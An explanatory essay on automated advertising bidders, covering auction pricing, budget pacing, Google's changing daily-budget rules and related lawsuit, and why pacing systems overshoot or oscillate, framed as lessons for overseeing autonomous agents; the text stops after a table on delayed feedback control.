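# Lessons for the oversight of autonomous agents from automated advertising bidding

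## How an automated bidder spends an advertiser's money

An automated bidder is software that sets bids in online ad auctions for an advertiser, given a goal and some limits. For example, an advertiser might want as many sales as possible on a budget of $500 a day, at an average cost of no more than $40 per sale. The software bids on ad slots one at a time, as people open web pages, type searches and scroll through apps. Researchers often call it an autobidder. The company that runs the auction, such as Google or Meta, usually supplies the bidder too, though independent firms also sell bidders.

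Advertisers have used these programs in some form for about two decades. *Auto-bidding and Auctions in Online Advertising*, a 2024 survey by Aggarwal, Badanidiyuru and colleagues at Google, describes the oldest product as one that needs only a daily budget and a list of keywords, and bids for as many clicks as the money will buy. A newer one seeks conversions, which are recorded actions the advertiser wants, such as a sale or a sign-up, and keeps their average cost at or below a target. A third also accounts for how much each conversion is worth.

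This history makes automated bidders a useful precedent for the AI agents that now shop, book and pay on people's behalf. The advertiser gives the software money to spend, and the software makes each purchase in a fraction of a second, far too many for a person to approve individually. It works toward a measured quantity, usually a count of recorded conversions, which stands in for what the advertiser actually wants. Supervision is imperfect because the people responsible mostly see totals and averages after the money has been spent, often in reports from the company that sold the ads. Any agent with a budget and a measurable task shares most of these features, although a bidder has a much narrower range of action, since it can do little more than name a price.

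### From page load to bill

*On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) describes how ads are sold on the open web. When someone opens a news site with room for an ad, the publisher (whoever controls the ad space) tells a supply-side platform, a service that sells space for publishers, that a slot is available for a user identified by a cookie. An ad exchange then auctions the slot. Demand-side platforms, which buy ads for advertisers across many auctions, each choose whether to bid and how much. The winner's ad appears on the page. The industry calls this real-time bidding, and each auction sells a single impression, meaning one showing of one ad to one person.

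To bid sensibly, the software has to estimate what the impression is worth. *Explaining AI marketing* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Google's bidder uses more than 20 signals at the moment of the auction, including the device, location, time of day and search query. A model turns such signals into probabilities. In an invented example, a shoe shop values a sale at $40, and the model predicts a 2% chance of a click and a 5% chance of a purchase after a click. Showing the ad once then has a one in a thousand chance of producing a sale, so it is worth 4 cents.

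What the shop pays depends on the auction format. In a second-price auction, the highest bidder wins and pays the runner-up's bid. If the shop bids 4 cents and its strongest rival bids 2, the shop wins and pays 2. Its bid determines whether it wins but does not affect the price, so as long as its budget is not tight, the shop has no reason to bid anything other than what the slot is worth to it. Economists call such an auction truthful. In a first-price auction, the winner pays its own bid. If the slot is worth 4 cents to the shop and it bids 4, it gains nothing by winning, so it has to bid less than the slot is worth and use what it knows about its rivals to guess how much less.

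Ad exchanges use both first-price and second-price auctions. *Auto-Bidding with Disentangled Advertiser Profiles and Train-Free Adaptation* (2026) describes the second-price rule as widely adopted, but Google moved its ad exchange to first-price auctions in 2019, and Twitter did the same for mobile apps in 2020. *A Survey on Bid Optimization in Real-Time Bidding Display Advertising* (2023) treats first-price bidding as a separate trend.

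Display ads are commonly priced per thousand impressions (CPM), so 2 cents a showing is a CPM of $20. Google earns money on a search ad only when someone clicks it, which *Annex B Market outcomes*, a 2025 document from the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), calls cost-per-click. At a click rate of 2%, a price of $1 per click averages the same 2 cents per showing, but the platform bears the risk that nobody clicks. The shop still bears the risk that nobody buys. Setting a target cost per sale does not normally remove that risk, because the shop still pays for clicks or impressions and the target only guides the bids.

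### Who delegates what

The advertiser decides what to sell, how much to spend and which recorded action counts as a conversion. Many advertisers pass these decisions to an agency, whose staff turn them into settings in an ad account. The bidder uses the settings to set prices, which people used to do themselves. According to *A Lightweight MPC Bidding Framework for Brand Auction Ads* (2026), advertisers in the early years set fixed bids to suit their objectives. Aggarwal and colleagues say the typical practice was to set one bid per collection of keywords.

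On the open web, the bidder belongs to a demand-side platform, which is at least in principle a separate business from the exchange and the publisher. The largest platforms no longer have that separation. Google and Meta have taken over the roles of both the supply-side and the demand-side platform, as *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) describes, and can show ads inside their own products. Automated bidding has replaced much of what a demand-side platform would have offered. The advertiser describes an audience and sets a budget, and the seller's software calculates how much the advertiser will bid.

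Not every automated bidder acts as an advertiser's agent, competing against the agents of other advertisers. *A Lightweight MPC Bidding Framework for Brand Auction Ads* separates research that optimises each campaign individually from research that solves one large allocation problem for the platform's overall objectives. In the centralised version, each advertiser's bidding strategy is a by-product of a calculation made for the platform.

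### The bidder's problem

The usual mathematical statement is short. Number the auctions j = 1, 2, … , m. Let vⱼ be the predicted value of winning auction j, let xⱼ be 1 if the bidder wins it and 0 if not, and let pⱼ be what the bidder pays, which is 0 for a loss. With a budget B and a target return τ (the Greek letter tau), the bidder should

maximise Σ xⱼvⱼ

subject to Σ pⱼ ≤ B

and Σ xⱼvⱼ ≥ τ · Σ pⱼ.

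The bidder tries to win as much total value as possible while spending no more than the budget and getting at least τ units of value for each unit of money. If value is a count of conversions, the last constraint is called a cost cap, because it limits the cost per conversion to at most 1/τ dollars. The cap applies to the average over all purchases, so a single conversion can cost far more than the cap if cheaper ones make up for it.

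Textbook auction theory assumes that bidders maximize the value they win minus the money they pay. *Chaos in Autobidding Auctions* (2026) gives reasons why ad bidders depart from this. Firms often fix a budget beforehand and then try to get the most out of it, so they don't weigh a dollar saved against a click gained. They can also check the result more easily, because they can look at what the bidder delivered without inferring what another strategy would have earned. Aggarwal and colleagues add that many advertisers find it hard to put a money value on a click or a conversion.

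A bidder that maximises total value, Σ xⱼvⱼ, gives no weight to unspent money, so its supervisor has only the advertiser's limits to restrain its spending. It will pay 10 for a slot worth 1 if the budget would otherwise go unspent and the average return stays above target, whereas a bidder that maximises value minus cost would not. One of the limits therefore usually binds, as Aggarwal and colleagues note, unless more spending would buy no more value. When a limit binds for every advertiser, the platform's revenue equals the sum of what those limits allow.

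### Pacing

Auctions arrive one after another, and a bidder that buys every slot worth its price may run out of money by mid-morning. Pacing means adjusting bids, or skipping some auctions, so that the budget lasts for its whole period. The common method is a pacing multiplier, a single number that scales every bid down.

Take four second-price auctions, arriving in order, and a budget of 11.

| Auction | Value | Highest rival bid | Value per unit of cost | Bidding full value | Bidding 0.7 × value |
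|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 5 | 1.20 | wins, pays 5 | bids 4.2, loses |
| 2 | 10 | 6 | 1.67 | wins, pays 6 | bids 7, wins, pays 6 |
| 3 | 8 | 3 | 2.67 | no money left | bids 5.6, wins, pays 3 |
| 4 | 5 | 2 | 2.50 | no money left | bids 3.5, wins, pays 2 |
| Total | | | | value 16, cost 11 | value 23, cost 11 |

Both bidders spend the whole budget. The one that shades its bids gets 23 instead of 16, because it skips the expensive slot at the start and still has money when the bargains arrive. No other selection of these slots within the budget does better.

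With a multiplier of 0.7, the bidder bids 0.7 × v for a slot it values at v. This beats a rival bid of p exactly when v/p is greater than 1/0.7, or about 1.43. The bidder therefore buys every slot that offers more than about 1.43 units of value per unit of cost and skips the rest, without knowing any rival's bid in advance. Any multiplier between 0.6 and 0.83 gives the same result in this example. At 0.5 the bidder also loses auction 2, spends only 5 and wins value 13, so scaling bids down too far wastes the budget by leaving too much of it unspent. Aggarwal and colleagues prove more generally that if the auction is truthful and the multiplier is set correctly, bidding in proportion to value wins the same slots as an optimal plan made with every price known beforehand.

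Setting it correctly is the difficult part, since nobody knows the day's prices in the morning. In practice, the survey explains, platforms estimate the multiplier from past data and correct it as they go. One rule of this kind, which Balseiro and Gur published in 2019, bids v/(1 + λ), where λ (lambda) starts at zero and changes after every auction:

new λ = old λ + η · (p − B/m), or zero if that comes out negative.

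Here B/m is the budget per auction and η (eta) is a step size. After an expensive purchase λ goes up and the next bids come down; after a cheap one, or a loss, the reverse happens. (The survey prints the bracket as B/m − p, which would raise bids after overspending. Its own description of the rule as self-correcting requires the opposite sign.)

On the four auctions above, B/m is 2.75, and the survey's guideline for the step size, one over the square root of the number of auctions, gives 0.5. Under the rule, the bidder bids 6 in auction 1, wins, and pays 5. This raises λ to 1.125 and lowers the next bid to 4.7, so the bidder loses auction 2, which it should have won. λ then falls back to zero, and the bidder wins auctions 3 and 4. It ends with a value of 19 at a cost of 10, a better result than bidding full value but worse than if it had known the right multiplier from the start.

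That shortfall arises because the bidder has to learn as it goes, and it becomes relatively small over many auctions. Balseiro and Gur proved that it grows no faster than the square root of the number of auctions, so a hundred times as many auctions raises the bound on the total loss only tenfold. The proof assumes that values and prices keep coming from the same distribution and that each auction is independent of the last, which real markets do not guarantee. Other systems use controllers from industrial engineering, which compare the actual rate of spending with a target rate and adjust bids to close the gap, though these corrections can overshoot.

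A bidder with a cost target may still pay more than the target in some auctions, which may surprise an advertiser. Suppose the bidder in the example must also get a return of at least 2, so that each unit of value may cost at most 0.5 on average. A cautious bidder would bid 0.5 × value, never paying more than the target for anything, and would win only auctions 3 and 4, for a return of 2.6. At a multiplier of 0.7 it also buys auction 2, which returns only 1.67 by itself, but the total value of 23 for a cost of 11 still meets the target. Under the optimal formula in the survey, whenever only the cost target binds, the bidder bids above the target and relies on cheap wins to bring the average cost down. If the required return rises to 2.2, the bidder can no longer buy auction 2, so it spends 5 and leaves 6 in the account.

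An algorithm can also enforce a budget more firmly than a cost target. A bidder can keep to a budget by stopping when the money runs out, and the algorithms in the research literature usually do, though commercial platforms use the word "budget" more loosely. A cost target depends on conversions that may not happen, and the values in all these formulas are predictions. If a model overstates every value by a factor of two, a bidder with only a budget is unaffected, because halving the multiplier produces the same bids. With a cost target, the same error makes each conversion look half as expensive as it is, and the bidder can pay up to twice the target until the error shows up in the count of actual conversions.

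*Auto-Bidding under Return-on-Spend Constraints with Uncertainty Quantification* (Han, Gan and colleagues, 2025) points out that much of the research avoids this difficulty by assuming the values are known. The paper's remedy is conformal prediction, which uses a model's past errors to put a range around each new prediction. The paper adds this technique to existing bidding algorithms and proves that, under its assumptions, the modified algorithms earn a high reward while keeping violations of the return target low. The technique cannot help where the recorded conversion was the wrong thing to count.

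The multiplier also depends on the second-price rule. Under first-price rules, the bidder in the example would pay its own bids of 7, 5.6 and 3.5 for the same three slots, a total of 16.1. Even with the lowest multiplier that could win auction 2, it would pay almost 14. To win all three slots for about 11, it would have to bid just over 60% of value in auction 2 and around 40% in the other two, which would require a good estimate of the rival bids in each auction.

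### How much of the market is automated

Nobody publishes an exact figure for the share of ad spending that goes through automated bidding. The best evidence concerns Performance Max, a type of campaign in which Google's software sets the bids and chooses where the ads run. Search Engine Land reported that Performance Max accounted for 62% of spending on Google Shopping ads in the fourth quarter of 2025, slightly less than a year earlier. *AI in Google Ads* (Coussons, 2026), a compilation by the founder of a marketing agency, cites a June 2025 study of 24,702 campaigns by the software firm Optmyzr, in which 51% of advertisers gave Performance Max more than half their budget.

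The advisory firm Madison and Wall, also in Coussons's compilation, forecasts $57 billion of "AI-powered" ad spending in the United States in 2026. That share looks much lower, at about 12%, but it is a share of the entire $475 billion US ad market. The firm attributes the growth to Performance Max and Advantage+, Meta's equivalent, so the forecast probably leaves out much of the ordinary search advertising in which a person picks the keywords and software sets the bids. The 12% is better read as the share of fully packaged campaigns than as the share of automated bids.

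Manual alternatives are disappearing. Microsoft announced that it would remove the maximum price-per-click field from new campaigns with automated strategies from October 2026, Rijo reports, and in August OpenAI made automated bidding the default for new ad groups in ChatGPT.

Advertisers have accepted this without being especially happy about it. In a survey of 1,306 paid-advertising professionals in late 2025, which Coussons also cites, 56% of Performance Max users named its black-box targeting as a frustration, yet 43% planned to increase their Performance Max budgets. One likely reason is that the software comes close to the target it is given. Smarter Ecommerce, which manages shopping campaigns, examined more than 4,000 Performance Max campaigns and found that they achieved between 95% and 116% of their target return on ad spending, though it said reliable results require at least 30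 conversions a month.

The limits are becoming more flexible. Google's 2026 announcement *New AI-powered bidding and budgeting innovations in Search and Shopping* describes a setting that lets the bidder fall short of the target return by an agreed tolerance to win customers it would otherwise miss. It also introduces "demand-led pacing", which spends more on busy days and less on slow ones. Google promises that spending will never exceed the advertiser's monthly budget or daily spending limit, both of which are different from the daily budget that the advertiser enters.

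## Google's daily budget and what a spending limit means

An advertiser who sets an average daily budget of $100 in Google Ads can pay up to $200 on a single day and up to $3,040 in a calendar month. In 2005 the same budget allowed up to $120 on a single day and $3,000 in a 30-day month. Google has changed the rules behind this setting at least three times since then, and the two changes that allowed more spending drew loud complaints. In each dispute, the software spent what Google had designed it to spend, and the disagreement was about whether the advertiser had authorised that spending.

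### The lawsuit over 120%

In August 2005 two advertisers sued Google over AdWords, now called Google Ads. They were CLRB Hanson Industries, a Minnesota printing company, and Howard Stern, a New Jersey man unrelated to the radio host. They objected that Google charged up to 120% of the daily budget on some days. They also objected that Google treated days when an advertiser had paused a campaign as days when the ads had failed to use up the budget, and used the unspent amount to offset overspending on other days.

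Suppose an advertiser with a budget of $100 a day paused a campaign for 10 days of a 30-day month. The advertiser would probably expect to pay at most $2,000 for the remaining 20 days. Under Google's rule, the monthly ceiling stayed at $3,000 despite the pause, so the ads could cost $120 on each of those days, or $2,400 in all, which is $400 more than the advertiser's expected maximum.

Google argued that the extra spending made up for slow days. Its AdWords glossary had explained this with the example of a $10 budget, under which an advertiser might pay $12 on one day but never more than $300 over a 30-day month. Judge James Ware accepted much of the argument in May 2008. According to *AdWords Daily Budget is actually monthly budget* (2008), a commentary by the law professor Rebecca Tushnet, he found this disclosure as prominent as the definition of the daily budget. Charging 120% of the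 daily budget was therefore not in itself a breach of contract, at least when it made up for an earlier shortfall. He added in a footnote that Google might breach the contract if it overspent on one day and then deliberately held ads back on another. An advertiser who sees only daily totals would have trouble telling whether Google had held ads back or few people had searched.

The contract claims survived for three groups: advertisers whose campaigns ran for less than a month, those whose campaigns ended partway through a month, and those who had paused their campaigns. A monthly average does little for someone who advertises for five days, because the campaign may end before slow days can offset the busy ones. Eric Goldman, another law professor, pointed out in *Google’s AdWords Contract Upheld Again, But Advertiser Lawsuit Against Google Continues* that this left very little money at stake,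 even for advertisers who had spent millions.

The false advertising and unfair competition claims also survived, because they depended on whether Google's statements would mislead a reasonable customer. Google had told advertisers that "you control the maximum you want to spend per day", but Tushnet reports that the explanation of the 20% allowance was well inside an agreement more than 100 pages long. Google could therefore comply with the contract and still mislead the advertisers who had signed it.

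In December 2008, Ware refused another Google request to end the case, and the parties settled the following March for $20 million in cash and advertising credits. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Notice of Pendency and Proposed Settlement of Class Action and Settlement Hearing* (2009), Google denied any wrongdoing, and the court had not decided the merits. The case therefore ended without a ruling on whether the budget display was deceptive.

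The plaintiffs' lawyers gave their reasons for settling in their motion for approval, *CLRB Hanson Industries, LLC et al v. Google Inc* (2009). Google had found old sign-up screens that appeared to disclose the 120% practice, and the plaintiffs were preparing to drop their claims about it for everyone who had joined before June 2005. The lawyers also estimated the maximum value of the remaining claims. A typical advertiser spent $16,000 a year, or $43.83 a day, so a day at 120% cost $8.76 extra. At that rate an advertiser would reach the monthly ceiling after 25 days, so the largest possible excess in a month was $219. Counting one such month for each of 900,000 advertisers gives $197 million. The lawyers thought the true figure was much lower. CLRB Hanson itself, which spent over $113,000 a year on AdWords, had paid an excess of $48.77 in its first month. Google estimated the overcharges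 from paused days at less than $5 million worldwide.

One objector, a law firm that said Google had overcharged it by $135,000, argued on appeal that the $20 million settlement was too small. *9th Circ. Won't Alter $20M Google AdWords Settlement* (Goldberg, 2012) reports that the Ninth Circuit rejected the challenge in January 2012. By then the case had lasted more than six years. Advertisers arguably gained more from the changes Google made during the lawsuit than from the settlement. In September 2006 the company stopped counting fully paused days as underdelivery, and it also explained the 120% allowance much more clearly.

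### From 20% over to double

On 4 October 2017 Google raised the most a campaign could spend in a day from 120% to 200% of its daily budget. Search Engine Land's *Google announces AdWords daily budgets can overspend by 2x, automatically* reported that the company announced the change on the day it took effect and offered no way to opt out. The monthly limit stayed at 30.4 times the daily budget, based on the average number of days in a month. Google uses the same multiplier all year, so a $100 daily budget can cost $3,040 even in a 28-day February, or nearly $109 a day.

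Google's argument for averaging holds for many advertisers. *About overdelivery and your average daily budget* explains that internet traffic fluctuates and that spending more on busy days makes up for quiet ones. For example, a campaign might be able to usefully spend $60 on Monday and $140 on Tuesday. A firm limit of $100 a day would hold it to $160 over the two days, while averaging would let it spend the full $200 that the advertiser was willing to pay. Someone who runs ads every day and thinks in monthly totals gets more for the money and pays no more than expected. Ginny Marvin, who wrote the Search Engine Land report and later became Google's liaison to advertisers, thought the idea made sense but complained that Google still offered only daily budgets, when most firms allocate money by the month.

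Other advertisers did intend their daily budget to limit spending each day. Search Engine Land's *The AdWords 2x budget change* (2017) quotes a heating and air-conditioning contractor in Florida who often had more work than he could handle and used the daily budget to limit the number of sales leads. He needed a steady flow of calls, not twice as many on Tuesday and none on Wednesday. Google replied that campaigns that had not been overspending were unlikely to start. That prediction may well have been right, but it did not give the contractor the daily limit he had been relying on.

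The new rule also allowed short campaigns to overspend by more. In Google's own example, an advertiser set budgets of $30, $40 and $50 on three successive days. The old rule allowed total spending of $144, and the new one allowed $240. Google said spending that much was highly unlikely and that its software would still aim for the daily budget multiplied by the number of days.

### A limit on the bill

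Google's spending limits cap what an advertiser is charged, but ads can keep running after a campaign reaches its limit. Google's *About spending limits* distinguishes the served cost, which is the cost of all the clicks or impressions a campaign received, from the billed cost, which is what the advertiser owes after adjustments. If a campaign with a $10 budget gets $23 worth of clicks in a day, the advertiser pays $20 and Google covers the other $3. Google says this happens rarely, when its systems don't detect in time that a campaign has reached its limit.

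This protects the advertiser's money better than it sounds, because Google pays for stopping late and so has a reason to stop promptly. It doesn't help the contractor, who has already received the calls. The protection also starts only at twice the daily budget. With a $10 budget, the advertiser pays for every click between $10 and $20, unless the campaign has reached its monthly limit. Advertisers can work out the difference between the two costs from a report, though both figures come from Google.

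Campaigns that pay per conversion are an exception because they have no daily spending limit, only the monthly one. By Google's formula, a campaign with a $10 daily budget could in principle cost $304 in one day.

According to Google's *How budget changes take effect*, Google bases each day's spending limit on the highest budget entered that day. In its example, an advertiser raises a $10 budget to $50 and then lowers it to $5. The bidder then works from the $5 budget, but Google may still charge up to $100 for that day. If someone types an extra zero into the budget field, the higher limit therefore remains for the rest of the day, even if they correct the entry within seconds.

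After an edit, the monthly limit becomes the amount already spent plus the new daily budget multiplied by the days left in the month. Suppose a campaign with a budget of $100 a day has spent $1,500 in the first 10 days of a 30-day month. Without an edit, it can spend at most $1,540 more, for a total of $3,040. If the advertiser cuts the budget to $90, the new limit is $1,500 plus 20 times $90, or $3,300, which is $260 higher than before the cut. The campaign no longer has to offset its early overspending by averaging less than its daily budget for the rest of the month. Google's pacing should make such heavy early spending uncommon, but the formula permits it, and advertisers are most likely to intervene when it happens.

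### Days switched off

An ad schedule sets the days and hours when a campaign may run. Until 2026, Google's software paced a scheduled campaign's spending towards the daily budget multiplied by the number of days it ran. It now paces spending towards the full 30.4 times the daily budget, however many days the schedule allows. Google began emailing some advertisers about the new rule in February 2026, and it took effect for a first group of accounts on 1 March. Cypress North's *Google Updates Ad Scheduling Budget Pacing* reports that the agency received notice on 20 April that the change would take effect on 1 June.

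Google illustrates this with a $100 budget. A campaign that runs 20 days a month used to pace towards $2,000 and now paces towards $3,040. One that runs 10 days used to pace towards $1,000 and now also paces towards $3,040, but the $200 daily limit caps its spending at $2,000. The daily limit sets the maximum spend for schedules of up to 15 days a month, and the monthly limit sets it for longer ones. The table applies these formulas to several schedules with the same budget.

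| Days the ads run | Old monthly target | Most it can now spend | Increase | Daily budget that restores the old total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 (weekends) | $800 | $1,600 | 100% | $50.00 |
| 10 | $1,000 | $2,000 | 100% | $50.00 |
| 17 (Monday to Thursday) | $1,700 | $3,040 | 79% | $55.92 |
| 20 | $2,000 | $3,040 | 52% | $65.79 |
| 22 (weekdays) | $2,200 | $3,040 | 38% | $72.37 |

The change affects only campaigns that are off for whole days. A shop that advertises from nine to five is affected if it skips Sundays, but not if it advertises every day. Even the specialist press had trouble with the details. Adegbola, in *Google changes budget pacing rules for scheduled campaigns*, warned advertisers whose schedules cover specific hours, though they are exempt according to Google's page. PPC Land (2026) calculated that a Monday-to-Thursday campaign on $56 a day could reach $1,904 in a month,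 but it applied only the daily limit. The monthly limit would stop the campaign at about $1,702.

Marvin, by then speaking for Google, said the change brought scheduled campaigns into line with the monthly limit that advertisers already saw and with the way other campaigns behaved. She said that neither limit had changed and that ads would still never run on a day that was switched off. Advertisers who wanted to spend less could set a lower budget, for example by halving a weekend campaign's budget to $50.

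The advertisers replied, in effect, that the schedule had been their spending limit. PPC Land reports that Jordan Fry, who runs a marketing firm and once worked at Google, described a client whose ads ran only while a sales team was there to answer the phone. That client could always have spent 30.4 times the daily budget in a month, but the bidder had never aimed for that total, and people had planned around how it behaved. Some commenters thought the motive was simply revenue. Karlijn Corbran, a media buyer, said the extra cost would be fine if leads rose in proportion, though nobody yet knew whether they would.

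Google is right that its published limits did not change, but its usual argument for averaging fits this case badly. Money left over from a slow Tuesday can reasonably go to a busy Wednesday, because the advertiser wanted ads on both days. If the advertiser has switched off Sundays, there is no shortfall to make up. Spending Sunday's budget on other days is close to what Google did with paused campaigns until September 2006, except that Google can now exceed the daily budget by 100%, where the limit was once 20%. Google gave notice this time and published the calculation for undoing the effect, but an advertiser who missed the email and changed nothing could see the monthly bill rise by half.

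How much spending rises depends on the bidder's goal. The bidder will try to spend the full amount if the campaign has no cost cap. A cap restrains it, although Marvin said that spending could still increase.

Google's *About spending limits* gives rules for edited budgets, edited schedules and campaigns that start mid-month, but none for a campaign that an advertiser pauses by hand for a week. Marvin discouraged repeated pausing because it can disrupt what the bidder has learned. She recommended lowering the budget instead, and said an "initial learning period" would follow. Rijo (2026) reports in *Google Ads PM says target or budget changes cause no learning period* that by October a Google product manager was saying that budget changes on steady campaigns cause no such period.

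### Who defines the limit

Google can enforce a fixed limit. Its campaign total budget, which it extended to search and shopping campaigns in January 2026, covers 3 to 90 days, and Google promises not to spend more than that budget. There is no daily limit within that period, and an existing campaign cannot switch to a total budget, so an advertiser has to start a new campaign and give up the old one's bidding history. Google also continues to add softer limits. In October 2026 it let advertisers cap spending on its less important channels at a percentage of the average daily budget, but only on a "best-effort basis" (Rijo, 2026, *Google Ads lets advertisers limit Display and partner spend by percentage*).

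The instruction "$100 a day" is incomplete because it doesn't specify the period over which the limit applies, how far spending may exceed it, or what happens on days when the buyer is switched off. A complete instruction might allow no more than $100 between one midnight and the next, with nothing carried over from other days and nothing added for days off. Google's averaging rule could be written out just as exactly, and many advertisers would choose it. Most of the trouble came from people whose budgets followed a different rule from the one they thought they had set.

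A limit also needs an owner who must consent before its meaning changes. Google writes the rule, runs the bidder, sends the bill and earns more when the advertiser spends more. That does not prove bad faith, and each change plausibly benefited some customers. But the changes of 2017 and 2026 both raised the amount Google could spend under settings that advertisers had not changed, and the only change that lowered it came during a lawsuit. A similar lawsuit would be harder to bring today. PPC Land's *Mass arbitration targets Google over alleged billions in ad overcharges* explains that Google's terms now require arbitration, which effectively rules out class actions. Few firms would arbitrate alone over $48.77.

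Some advertisers add their own limit to Google's. Adalysis' *Daily stop* describes a tool that checks a campaign's spending twice an hour, pauses the campaign once it passes its daily budget, and restarts it after midnight. The tool can miss up to half an hour of spending, but Google cannot change its threshold. A platform could offer much the same protection by keeping the old meaning of a limit until the customer accepts a new one. Under that rule, the 20-day campaign in June 2026 would have kept pacing towards $2,000 until its owner agreed to $3,040.

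## Why pacing systems overshoot and oscillate

A bidder can overspend an agreed limit because its running total of spending is never fully up to date. Adalysis's tool can miss half an hour of spending. A platform's own systems have shorter delays, but many servers may be buying for the same campaign at once. The overshoot is roughly the spending rate multiplied by the delay, so if the servers together spend $10 a minute and the running total arrives five minutes late, they will overspend by about $50.

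A second problem is that software using old figures to correct its spending can swing above and below its target. A third arises when many bidders adjust at once and keep changing each other's prices. Platforms have measured overshoot in live systems. Researchers recorded bidders repeatedly reacting to each other's bids in the early 2000s, but most of what they know about larger groups comes from mathematical models.

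### Spending in flight

Pinterest's engineers explained the problem of late data in 2017, in Confluent's *Using Kafka Streams API for Predictive Budgeting*. They imagine an advertiser who pays $0.10 per impression and has a budget of $100 a day, enough for 1,000 impressions. The company selling the ads gets its spending totals five minutes late, so it shows the ad 1,100 times. The advertiser still pays only $100, and the company has given away 100 impressions it could have sold to someone else.

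If a five-minute delay produced 100 extra impressions, the ad must have been appearing about 20 times a minute when the budget ran out. A thousand impressions spread evenly over a day is less than one a minute, and at that rate the same delay would have produced only three or four extra. The overshoot therefore depends on how fast the campaign is buying when it should stop.

In the example, faster reporting cuts the free impressions from 100 to 10, but it helps less when advertisers pay per click. A second advertiser, also with a budget of $100 a day, pays $2 per click and gets 60 clicks instead of the 50 its budget covers. When the fiftieth click arrives, the ad is already on other people's screens, and some of them then click it. Even an up-to-date total of past spending would not include those clicks.

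Pinterest therefore began to estimate in-flight spending, the expected cost of ads that it has placed but not yet charged for. Each placement adds

price × chance that the user sees the ad × chance that the user then clicks.

The last factor is 1 for an advertiser who pays per impression. Suppose a click costs $2, half of the placed ads come into view, and 5% of those get a click. Each placement then adds 5 cents to in-flight spending. Pinterest stops placing an ad when actual and in-flight spending together exceed the daily budget. With 200 such placements outstanding, a campaign with a $100 daily budget therefore stops when actual spending reaches $90, which leaves $10 for the clicks still to come.

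This makes the campaign stop before its budget runs out, but it adds a new source of error. If the estimate is too high, some of the budget goes unspent, and if it is too low, Pinterest still gives away clicks. The estimate also has to spread quickly, and Pinterest wanted it to reach more than 1,000 machines in under 10 seconds. The engineers say that overdelivery fell significantly, but they give no figure. In a 2022 talk hosted by Confluent, Reddit's engineers reported a similar improvement after they replaced batch totals with real-time ones, but their summary has a placeholder instead of a figure for the dollar savings.

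Giving each server its own share of the budget reduces the need for a shared total, but it works badly for small budgets. Microsoft's *Daily Pacing*, a help page for ad buyers, warns that the margin for error grows as the budget shrinks, because thousands of servers each need a portion. If 2,000 servers split a $20 budget equally, each would get one cent, which is not enough for one impression at a CPM of $20. Microsoft also advises customers to change running campaigns as little as possible. A change can make a campaign win more auctions, and the campaign may overspend before the pacing software adjusts.

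### DoorDash's fast finish

Some of the most detailed recent figures on overshoot come from the American delivery company DoorDash, which charges for an ad when someone clicks it and then places an order. A customer might click at 8:50 p.m., while the campaign still has money for the day, and order at 9:10, when it has none. Faster computers cannot shorten that delay. DoorDash still charges for the late order and takes the money from the advertiser's monthly budget, so the advertiser pays for the overshoot, whereas at Pinterest the company absorbs it.

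*Smart Fast Finish* (Garg, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) reports that DoorDash's large "enterprise" campaigns overspent their goals by about 11.5% in the last week of May 2024. Because some campaigns may already have used up their monthly budgets by then, the team also checked the first week of June and found overspending of nearly 25%. Even a small daily excess can leave a campaign with no money for ads in the last several days of the month.

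Part of the cause was a feature intended to prevent underspending. DoorDash held campaigns back for most of the day, then removed the restraint in the last few hours so that they would spend the rest of their budgets, a practice the industry calls a fast finish. LinkedIn's 2014 system, as Garg and colleagues describe it, aimed to spend the budget in 22 hours and dropped all pacing for the last two. A fast finish raises the spending rate just as the budget is about to run out, when delayed data does the most damage.

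DoorDash's remedy was to start the fast finish later for campaigns with a history of overspending, and to phase it in over an hour. With the paper's example settings, a campaign that usually overspends by 3% starts its fast finish at about 8:24 p.m., one that overspends by 10% at about 9:20, and one that overspends by 50% at 10:48.

While building this, the engineers found that starting later could bring the overspending back. A later start reduces overspending, which improves the campaign's record, which moves the start earlier again. They broke the loop by letting the start time move only later and recalculating it afresh after a set period, such as a week or six months. This solution is crude, because a campaign that had one unusual week keeps its late start until the next recalculation. Garg and colleagues list finding a better one as an open problem.

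DoorDash tested the new system for a week by splitting each campaign's budget between the old version and the new one. Average overdelivery was 7.0% under the old version and 4.7% under the new, so about two thirds of the measured overshoot remained. For the 28 largest campaigns, the averages were 7.7% and 4.1%. Garg and colleagues acknowledge that statistical significance is hard to reach with so few advertisers. A week is also too short to show how the one-way rule performs with months of changing history.

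### Correcting with old information

Most pacing systems use feedback control to correct the gap between actual and planned spending, much as a thermostat corrects temperature. Deepak Agarwal and colleagues described LinkedIn's system in *Budget pacing for targeted online advertisements at LinkedIn* (2014). They explained that without pacing, advertisers with successful ads quickly ran out of money and dropped out of the auctions, which hurt both the advertisers and LinkedIn's revenue.

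Their system changes how often a campaign enters auctions and leaves its bids unchanged. According to BestHub's *Budget Pacing for Targeted Online Advertisements*, a summary of the paper, the system divides the day into equal windows and uses a forecast of how often the ad could appear to plan how much the campaign should have spent by the end of each window. If spending gets ahead of the plan, the system lowers the probability that the campaign enters each auction. If spending falls behind, the system raises that probability. A tuning factor sets the size of each change.

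This method, known as throttling, is widespread. *Dynamic Budget Throttling in Repeated Second-Price Auctions* (2024) lists Facebook, Google, LinkedIn and Yahoo as users. Gui, Nair and Niu (2021) use its random exclusions as a natural experiment to measure what ads achieve.

The right size for a correction depends on how old the data is. Suppose a campaign should spend $10 a minute, but a lasting rise in traffic pushes spending to $14. The controller changes the spending rate by the full gap between $10 and the latest reported figure. With current data, it cuts the rate by $4 after the first minute, and spending returns to $10.

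Now suppose that reports arrive one minute late. After minute 1, the latest report still shows $10, so the controller does nothing. After minute 2, the report shows $14, and the controller correctly cuts $4. Spending in minute 3 is back at $10, but the next report describes minute 2, so the controller cuts another $4. Spending drops to $6 and stays there until reports of the low figure arrive, and then the controller makes the same mistake in the other direction. The table shows dollars spent per minute for this controller and two others, one that corrects by 25% of the reported gap and one that corrects by 125%.

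| Minute | Current data, full correction | Late data, full correction | Late data, 25% correction | Late data, 125% correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14 | 14 | 14 | 14 |
| 2 | 10 | 14 | 14 | 14 |
| 3 | 10 | 10 | 13 | 9 |
| 4 | 10 | 6 | 12 | 4 |
| 5 | 10 | 6 | 11.25 | 5.25 |
| 6 | 10 | 10 | 10.75 | 12.75 |
| 7 | 10 | 14 | 10.44 | 18.69 |
| 8 | 10 | 14 | 10.25 | 15.25 |

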